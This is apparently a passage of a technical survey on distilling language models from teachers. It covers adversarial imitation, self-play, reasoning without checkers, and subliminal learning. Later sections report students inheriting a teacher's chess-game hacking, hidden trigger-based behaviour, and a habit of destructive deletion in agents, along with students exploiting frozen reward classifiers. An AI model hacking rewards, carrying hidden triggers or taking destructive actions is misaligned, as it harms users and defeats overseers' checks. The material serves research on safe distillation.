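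GAIL needs fresh rollouts in every round because a classifier trained on an earlier version of the student may misjudge the current one. Training is unstable because the student and the classifier each change what the other has to learn. If the classifier becomes too accurate, it easily recognises all the student's attempts, and its scores no longer separate the better ones from the worse. The student learns to exploit the classifier's errors when the classifier is too weak.

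### Two attempts to avoid the contest

At Google DeepMind, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had trouble with GAIL on language models. It worked on Google's T5 models only if they had already been trained by cloning, and it was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. The team's main method drops the classifier. They rearranged an existing algorithm, IQLearn, into the log-loss of cloning plus a penalty:

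$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) + \lambda\big(v(s) + \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

The value $v(s)$ estimates how good the text so far is and is computed from the student's raw token scores. $s'$ is the text with the new token added, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. The expression being squared is the reward that the student's probabilities imply for the token, so the penalty ties each choice to what comes after it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives plain cloning. The formula uses only the teacher's text, so the student doesn't have to write anything during training.

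A training step with IQLearn took 196 milliseconds on the smallest T5 model, compared with 189 for cloning, and 1,355 on the largest, compared with 1,031. Including the time to sample the student's text, GAIL took three to six times as long as cloning, partly because its batches were larger. IQLearn brought small gains in accuracy and clearly more varied text. Adding the student's own samples increased variety further but barely changed accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a model can't take back a token, so it has little chance to practise recovering from mistakes.

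In the version with student samples, the inferred rewards on summaries had a rank correlation of 0.64 with how much each summary overlapped with a reference. On school mathematics, their correlation with answer correctness was only 0.17. A reward inferred from demonstrations can therefore track resemblance to the teacher much better than it tracks success.

SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), keeps the contest but makes the student its own opponent. In each round, the current student $\pi_t$ answers the training prompts. A new version then trains to prefer the demonstration $y$ to the old version's answer $y'$ by minimising

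$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}\big), \qquad r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old model's acts as the reward, so SPIN doesn't need a separate classifier. The new model then replaces the old one.

One example prompt asks how people in Southampton mostly commute. The cloned student invented exact percentages for cars, public transport and bikes, while the demonstration began by admitting that it had no current data. After one round of SPIN, the student made the same admission and gave no percentages. Cloning would only have made the demonstration more likely, whereas SPIN also makes the invented answer less likely. The same mechanism could do harm if the demonstration confidently stated a fact and the student's own answer was "I'm not sure".

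The student was a 7B model that had already cloned the dataset. Over four rounds, SPIN raised the student's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, with more than half of the gain in the first round. Two more passes of cloning added less than a point. After two rounds, the SPIN model also scored higher than a model trained on 62,000 preference judgements from GPT-4. The paper describes its demonstrations as human data, but OpenAI's models had written the dialogues, so more could be bought. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits how much the student can improve, since training has nothing left to correct once the student's answers match the data.

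### Why go through a reward at all?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, show that these gains are harder to explain than they look. If SPIN used a linear loss and fresh samples from the current student, its average update would be the same as cloning's. The extra term pushes down the student's own answers, and its average is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

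SPIN's loss is curved and its samples come from the previous version of the model, so this result doesn't contradict its scores. A more general puzzle is why learning a reward would help, since a reward learned from a dataset can't contain more information about the task than the dataset does, and sampling from the student adds none. Swamy and colleagues prove that learning a reward and then optimising it leads to the same policy as training on the data directly, under idealised conditions that include the reward model and the policy being able to represent the same set of functions.

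Their experiments gave a different result. They used human choices between pairs of summaries instead of demonstrations. One student trained directly on the choices. The other trained on the best and worst of 25 new summaries of each post, as ranked by a reward model trained on the same choices. Both students started from the same model and used the same optimiser and settings, yet the second did consistently better. Nearly tripling the second student's prompts barely helped, so having more samples probably doesn't explain its advantage.

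Swamy and colleagues propose that checking an answer is easier to learn than producing one. In a maze, a path is good if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a varied set of examples can teach that rule, whereas a policy has to learn the right direction in every cell. If the learner finds the simple rule first, reinforcement learning has to consider only the policies that are best under some simple rule, which is a much smaller set. In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the summariser picked good summaries almost as well as one of the summariser's size. This evidence is indirect and comes from a single task. If the argument is right, learning a reward first should help less when checking an answer is as hard as producing one.

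### Learning to reason without an answer checker

A later method, RARO, allows a rough test of that prediction. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, wanted to train a model to reason from demonstrations that contain only finished answers. Cloning can't do this directly. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is a sum over every chain of reasoning $z$ that could lead to it,

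$$\pi_\theta(a\mid q)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(a,z\mid q)$$

and there are far too many chains to add up. RARO leaves the student free to reason as it likes and judges only the answer.

1. The student reasons about each question and answers it several times.
2. A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, compares each answer with the teacher's. It reasons too, then either picks the one it takes to be the teacher's or declares a tie.
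3. The student earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, and the critic earns 1 if it picks the teacher's. Both earn a partial reward for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both roles together.

If the critic earns a reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie, it should do so whenever it is less than 55% sure of its choice. Without the tie option, it would have to guess between equally good answers, which would add noise to the student's reward. Half of the critic's training uses answers from earlier rounds. When these were removed, the student cycled through old ways of fooling the critic that the critic could no longer detect, and a 1.5B student's score on the DeepMath problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with cloning.

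| Test and student size | Cloning | Best other method without a checker | RARO | RL with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | Not available |

In Countdown, the task is to combine four numbers to make 24, and a solution takes a search to find but only a line of arithmetic to check. On this task, RARO closed 81% of the gap between cloning and reinforcement learning that uses a real checker. DeepMath is a set of general mathematics problems, where checking an answer often means solving the problem again. A student of the same size closed only 37% of the gap there. The argument from easier checking predicts this difference, though the two tests also differ in other ways and the 7B student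 closed 64% of the gap on DeepMath.

On mathematics, the critic may also have used the teacher's answer as an answer key, but it could judge without one. When it ran a knockout tournament among 16 of the 1.5B student's answers to each DeepMath problem, accuracy rose to 53.6%.

The poetry result is closer to the intended use, since no program can check a poem. GPT-5 judged the poems, so the figures measure only one model's preferences. The rewards of the student and critic also oscillated during training on poems, a common problem with adversarial methods. Even on Countdown, where training was steady, RARO needed more steps than reinforcement learning with a checker.

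GPT-5 also wrote the Countdown demonstrations. Cai and colleagues didn't test a teacher that supplied its reasoning along with its answers, as DeepSeek's teacher did. Their closest baseline, in which the untrained student made up reasoning for the teacher's answers, scored 12.5%.

### GAD: a classifier for a black-box teacher

GAD (Generative Adversarial Distillation) applies the idea behind GAIL to a teacher that returns only text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected answers from GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts. The classifier starts as a copy of the student and gives each complete answer one score, $D$. It trains to score the teacher's answer $y^*$ above the student's answer $y$ by minimising

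$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y^*)-D(y)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The student writes eight answers to each prompt and trains by reinforcement learning with $D$ as the reward. Before this contest begins, the student clones the teacher's answers for one pass while the classifier practises on the same data.

GPT-4o graded the results. A 14B student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after cloning and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. On prompts from another collection, Dolly, the student scored 49.1 before training, 48.2 after cloning and 50.4 after GAD. Human raters preferred the GAD student's answers to the cloned student's in most comparisons.

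Matching the teacher required little improvement, since the student started within two points of it. GAD's answers were also longer, averaging 439 tokens against 329 for the teacher and 319 for the cloned student, which may have influenced the grades. Gudibande and colleagues had found that raters can like an imitator's answers even when its knowledge hasn't improved, and GAD's tests measured only how good the answers seemed to a judge.

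The experiments also show that the method is sensitive to how the classifier is trained. With a frozen classifier, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable when the classifier kept learning. Without the classifier's practice pass, a 7B student scored 49.0, slightly below cloning's 49.2, while the full method scored 50.8. A classifier larger than the student did no better than one of equal size.

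Ye and colleagues call the method stable, but *SODA* (2026) describes it as severely unstable and says it uses too much memory. *SODA* proposes a rival method that replaces adversarial training with preference training, which needs no additional model and no continuous sampling. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the adversarial approach.

### When to ask the teacher again instead

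Training the 14B student with GAD took about 30 hours on 16 graphics processors, which would cost $1,200 at the rental price of $2.50 per processor-hour assumed earlier. The student wrote about 3.2 million answers during adversarial training, totaling about 1.3 billion tokens. Having a language model grade all of them would cost about $130 in input tokens with GPT-6 Luna and over $10,000 with Claude Fable 5.2, excluding the prompts, the grades and any reasoning. Training a classifier can therefore save money when the teacher is expensive, but it saves little when a cheap model judges well enough. A student might also learn to exploit a teacher used as a fixed judge, as happened with the frozen classifier.

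For a coding agent, the case for asking the teacher again looks even stronger. A learned reward, like a judge's verdict, doesn't identify the right edit, so the student has to try that edit before the reward can reinforce it. A teacher can supply the edit for about 4 cents at Fable 5.2's prices, while each extra student attempt takes another 40 turns and another test run. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes this direction, using communication with a black-box teacher on long tasks.

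No one has compared any of the four language-model methods with returning to the teacher for corrections on the same budget. The only other form of distillation that GAD tested was cloning, and neither SPIN nor RARO went back to the models that had written their demonstrations. Until someone runs that comparison, the case for inferring a reward is strongest on tasks where asking the teacher more questions wouldn't help. The teacher may be a poet who no longer answers questions, or a commercial model that returns answers without its reasoning. Another query to such a model yields only another finished answer, and the student still has to work out how to reach it.

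## What demonstrations cannot teach, and what they teach unintentionally

Even if a student could query its teacher without limit, the teacher would show only what it would do itself. Whether the student can do better depends partly on how closely it copies the teacher.

### Why an exact copy never beats the best teacher

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that exact imitation has a ceiling. Suppose $k$ teachers each answer an equal share of the same questions. With unlimited data, the log-loss is lowest when the student's policy is the average of theirs:

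$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

The student's expected reward is then the average of the teachers' expected rewards, or the same as the teacher's if there is only one. If three teachers get 60%, 70% and 80% of the questions right, the student gets 70%.

The proof assumes that the student samples its actions from the distribution it learned. A student that always takes its most likely action follows a different policy. Suppose a teacher chooses the right action 40% of the time and each of six wrong ones 10% of the time. A student that copies this distribution exactly and samples from it is also right 40% of the time, but one that always takes the most likely action is always right. When several teachers wrote the data, taking the most likely action amounts to a majority vote among them.

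Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in online games between players below a set rating. The models saw only the moves and the result, not the board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, probably those where a weak player tends to blunder.

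But a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the data. If most of the players make the same mistake, a majority vote among them won't correct it.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two more ways for a student to outdo its teachers. The researchers invented a world of fictional facts and fine-tuned GPT-2 on what simulated experts wrote about it. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made unrelated mistakes about the rest, the student answered over 80% of questions correctly by choosing its most likely answer. The student can also learn from different experts on different subjects, if they write more about what they know, and it can combine facts from several experts. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born, the student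 may be able to name the birthplace of the book's author, which neither expert could do.

A student may also know more than its teacher from the start. In 2023, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and GPT-4 outperformed the model that produced them, a result known as weak-to-strong generalisation. With an extra term in the loss that favoured its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The weak labels probably showed GPT-4 which task to do more than how to do it. GPT-4 still performed worse than it could have with correct labels.

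### Going past the teacher by trial and error

The best-known way to surpass a teacher is to imitate first and then practise. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by predicting the moves of strong human Go players, improved by playing against itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described the following year, learned only from games against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played less well.

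Go is unusually well suited to this approach because the rules determine who won and a computer can play millions of games. With language models, imitation often works better when a stronger model already exists. For example, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter base model both ways, and it did far better by imitating R1 than by reinforcement learning. But that comparison leaves out the trial and error that went into R1, which began with R1-Zero making millions of attempts without any demonstrations of reasoning to copy.

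The student in Lyu and colleagues' experiments was still behind its teacher after training on corrected runs, and overtook it only after reinforcement learning. By contrast, the distilled student that Cui and colleagues tested solved no problem that it couldn't have solved before distillation, given enough attempts. A developer whose model is behind another can therefore use imitation to catch up cheaply, but a developer with the best model needs a reward or some way of combining several teachers to improve further.

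### When the best teacher is not the best choice

Small students may be unable to represent what a strong teacher does. Apple's *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts a student's loss on text from four quantities:

$$L_S \approx L_S(N_S, D_S, N_T, D_T)$$

$N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $N_T$ and $D_T$ are the same two numbers for the teacher. In Apple's experiments, improving the teacher lowered the student's loss, $L_S$, only up to a point, and further improvement made the student worse. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. A better teacher gives the student a better target, but the student matches it less closely, and the KL divergence between them grew with the teacher's ability in every case.

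*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size, which would spare developers a search. Later results suggest that size is only part of the answer. Li, Zuo and colleagues' student learned nothing from the larger teacher, even though that teacher scored only slightly higher than the small one that helped it.

How well a student learns from demonstrations also depends on its earlier training. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) measures a "learnability gap", which is negative when a student learns less from long reasoning than from short, or less from a large teacher's reasoning than from a small one's. Small models without instruction tuning had more trouble with the harder data than those with it, while models specialised in mathematics usually had less trouble than general ones.

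Despite the capacity gap, the small students that DeepSeek and the Alibaba group trained learned a great deal from much larger teachers. The gap means that a different teacher might have done better, and low prices make it practical to test others. Reasoning traces averaged 11,593 tokens in one of Guha and colleagues' tests. At that length, 10,000 traces would cost about $58 from GPT-6 Luna and $4,600 from Claude Fable 5.2.

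### A preference hidden in numbers

Demonstrations can also teach things they don't appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment as follows.

1. Instruct the teacher to love an animal, such as wolves.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
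3. Discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a student on these answers by cloning. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. With the model's default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), a student trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers.

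A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two internal parameters, $a$ and $b$, and a higher $a$ makes it fonder of wolves. The numbers it writes depend on $3a + b$. Raising $a$ by 0.2 in the teacher raises this sum by 0.6. A student trained to match the teacher's numbers must also raise the sum, and gradient descent does this by increasing $a$ three times as much as $b$. The student becomes fonder of wolves even though its data contains only numbers. If a different model's numbers depended on $-3a + b$, the same training would lower $a$.

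Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's parameters from the shared starting point, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the visible outputs respond to small changes there. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its own change is

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

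where $\eta$ is the step size. The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher got there by a small step that lowered some loss, such as one for failing to name wolves, the student's step can't raise that loss either, to a first approximation. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because then $J$ is not the same for both.

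*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the first training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked the later steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three that mean nothing. The teacher trained on the digits. The student started with the same parameters as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

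Over 100 repetitions, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Its steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed that slight component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. This result is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the method is not yet a practical defence because they had to know which skill to remove. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* to explain why having more of the meaningless outputs makes the transfer stronger.

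### How fragile is the effect?

In language models, the effect depends heavily on the details of training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition whose size is set by its *rank*. With the default prompt, the wolf preference was weak at rank 4, strongest at rank 32 and weak again at rank 512, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The prompt also mattered. Mentions of wolves reached 97.9% when training and testing both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. When they trained with the default prompt but removed it for testing, mentions fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

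In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training. They trace it to a *steering vector*, a fixed set of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. The teacher's instruction acts much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher as the teacher wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The vector's side effects on the choice of numbers differ from model to model, which explains why the preference doesn't normally pass between models.

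Subliminal learning also occurred in the digit network, where all the weights were trained, so it isn't always an artefact of LoRA. It can also transmit more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student that cloned the answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they could construct reached 48.8%, so a single vector doesn't account for the full improvement. A student built on a different company's model did not improve.

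In another of their tests, the teacher cheated at a chess game that a player could win only by hacking it, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained only on this teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students answered in French for 23.5% of those prompts and none of the others, so a test without women's names would have missed this behavior.

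The chess students and these French-speaking ones learned by matching the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. When students trained only on sampled text, the French habit required 50 times as much data and peaked at 17%. Access to a teacher's probabilities, which makes distillation efficient, may therefore also make unwanted traits easier to pass on.

In practice, teacher and student often share a starting model, as when a developer merges specialists trained from one model or when a model teaches itself. They usually don't when a developer buys text from another company. Switching from imitation to a reward may not prevent hidden preferences from transferring. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden preference reached a student trained only on its own outputs, through the scores the judge gave them. There was no detectable transfer when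 the judge was a different model.

Testing a student only for its teacher's known traits can miss other traits it has acquired. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities. In 75% of cases, the student's preference for some other answer increased more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student prefer green. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead identifies acquired traits from the change in the student's weights, without needing the training data.

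### An agent that learns to delete

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tests whether a destructive habit can pass from one agent to another. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete a file or account. They then had the teacher write plans for harmless jobs, such as recording the results of a load test, and filtered out any plan containing a word related to deletion. They trained a student based on the same model on the remaining plans.

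They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity, and carried out its actions in a simulated system. The students in the middle rows of the table had teachers without the destructive habit.

| Agent | Runs that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to choose reversible actions | 11.2% |
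| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 33.9% |

The comparison with the reversible teacher is the fairest because the two teachers trained on the same tasks in the same format, and it still shows a difference of 23 points. However, results varied greatly between training runs. In a simpler test without execution, three students of the deleting teacher chose a destructive action first on 9%, 38% and 60% of tasks. When a task forbade destruction, students nearly always complied.

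Filtering may have passed on some of the information, because it kept between 64 and 245 of the teacher's 400 plans, and that selection could itself reflect the teacher's habit. A language model that checked each plan separately removed only one more out of 1,200, and the student still picked up the habit. Dang and colleagues also report transfer from a Llama teacher to a Qwen student, whose rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, which would contradict the rule about shared models. But in the same test, the harmless random tasks raised a Llama student's rate by 15 points, so the format of the training data could explain the increase.

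*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) varied how much of the teacher's safety training had been undone. Llama-2 students picked up unsafe behaviour only when this passed a threshold, whereas in Qwen2.5 students unsafe behaviour increased continuously as more of the training was undone. A developer therefore can't assume that a teacher with slightly weakened safety training is harmless.

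### The robot that copies only the failures

Imperfect copying can cause trouble even when the teacher has no bad habits. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in *Against mimicry*, an early essay on Arbital. A person stacks blocks in three seconds, but the pile collapses 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

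By most measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, even though the person would rather it stacked slowly than failed. No demonstration shows slow stacking, so any chance of it makes the reverse KL divergence infinite. The person fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a divergence of only $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0. The log-loss used in cloning also favours failure, because the robot can't match the fast successes but can make the recorded failures more probable. A GAIL-style classifier would also immediately distinguish slow stacking from the demonstrations.

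Failure does little harm with blocks, but it is more worrying when a capable agent's plan begins with a step that is dangerous for anyone who can't finish the plan. Suppose a teacher replaces a database by deleting the old tables and then writing new ones. A student that copies the deletion but can't write the new tables leaves the user worse off than if it had refused the job. Similarly, AggreVaTe fails on the cliff road because the teacher can finish the drive and the student can't.

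Experiments with language-model agents support the worry only indirectly. He, Chen and colleagues found that cloning a stronger teacher slightly lowered a competent coding agent's score. In LEAP, a student that copied a teacher with free use of hidden information failed nearly all its household tasks, but that student lacked the teacher's knowledge rather than its skill. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench give a zero both to an agent that does nothing and to one that wrecks the code, so they can't show whether a failed attempt was worse than none. A useful test would score the state that the agent leaves behind, as Dang and colleagues did for deleted files.

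Christiano suggests bringing back some optimisation, for example by having a person rate how well each action achieves what the demonstrator intended. A rater would approve of the robot stacking blocks slowly. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* looks for a way to combine such approval with imitation, because practical systems are likely to be stronger than people in some respects and weaker in others. Another answer is to change the demonstration. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the demonstrator can inspect what the learner has learned before deciding what to show it. A demonstrator who knew the robot's limits could stack the blocks slowly.

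### How far the teacher's behaviour limits the student's

Imitation appeals to safety researchers because, as Arbital puts it, a perfect copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". If the person being copied wouldn't plot to seize power, neither would the copy. A system that maximises a reward doesn't offer this assurance, because the highest-scoring behaviour may be one that nobody has demonstrated.

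For an imperfect copy, the assurance becomes an inequality. For any event $E$ in a complete run, such as deleting a customer's data,

$$P_{\text{student}}(E) \le P_{\text{teacher}}(E) + d$$

where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. With a deterministic teacher, $d$ is at most the chance that the student departs from the teacher at least once in a run. In the earlier example with a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations guaranteed a chance of at most 1.8%. That may be acceptable for failed bug fixes but not for disasters. Guaranteeing one in a million would take about 18 million demonstrations.

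Even that requires a student that can represent the teacher, has the same information as the teacher, and is given the same kinds of task as in training. The block-stacking robot fails the first requirement. The wolf experiment fails the third, because the student was trained on numbers and then asked about animals. A low average loss per token is also not enough, since some students matched their teacher's tokens but kept generating until they reached the length limit.

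Methods that make a student better than its teacher also weaken the assurance that it will behave like its teacher. A chess model that always plays its most likely move no longer follows the distribution of moves of the players it learned from, and reinforcement learning after cloning can move a student arbitrarily far from its teacher. Developers therefore have to choose how much of that assurance to give up for a more capable student.

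The teacher in $P_{\text{teacher}}(E)$ has also changed since Christiano wrote. He had a human demonstrator in mind, but today's teacher is often a model that was itself trained on rewards and may have learned to exploit them. A student that copied it exactly would also copy any exploits. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks instead of relying on inspecting the training data. If 3,000 independent test runs produce no case of a given harm, its rate on such tasks is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.
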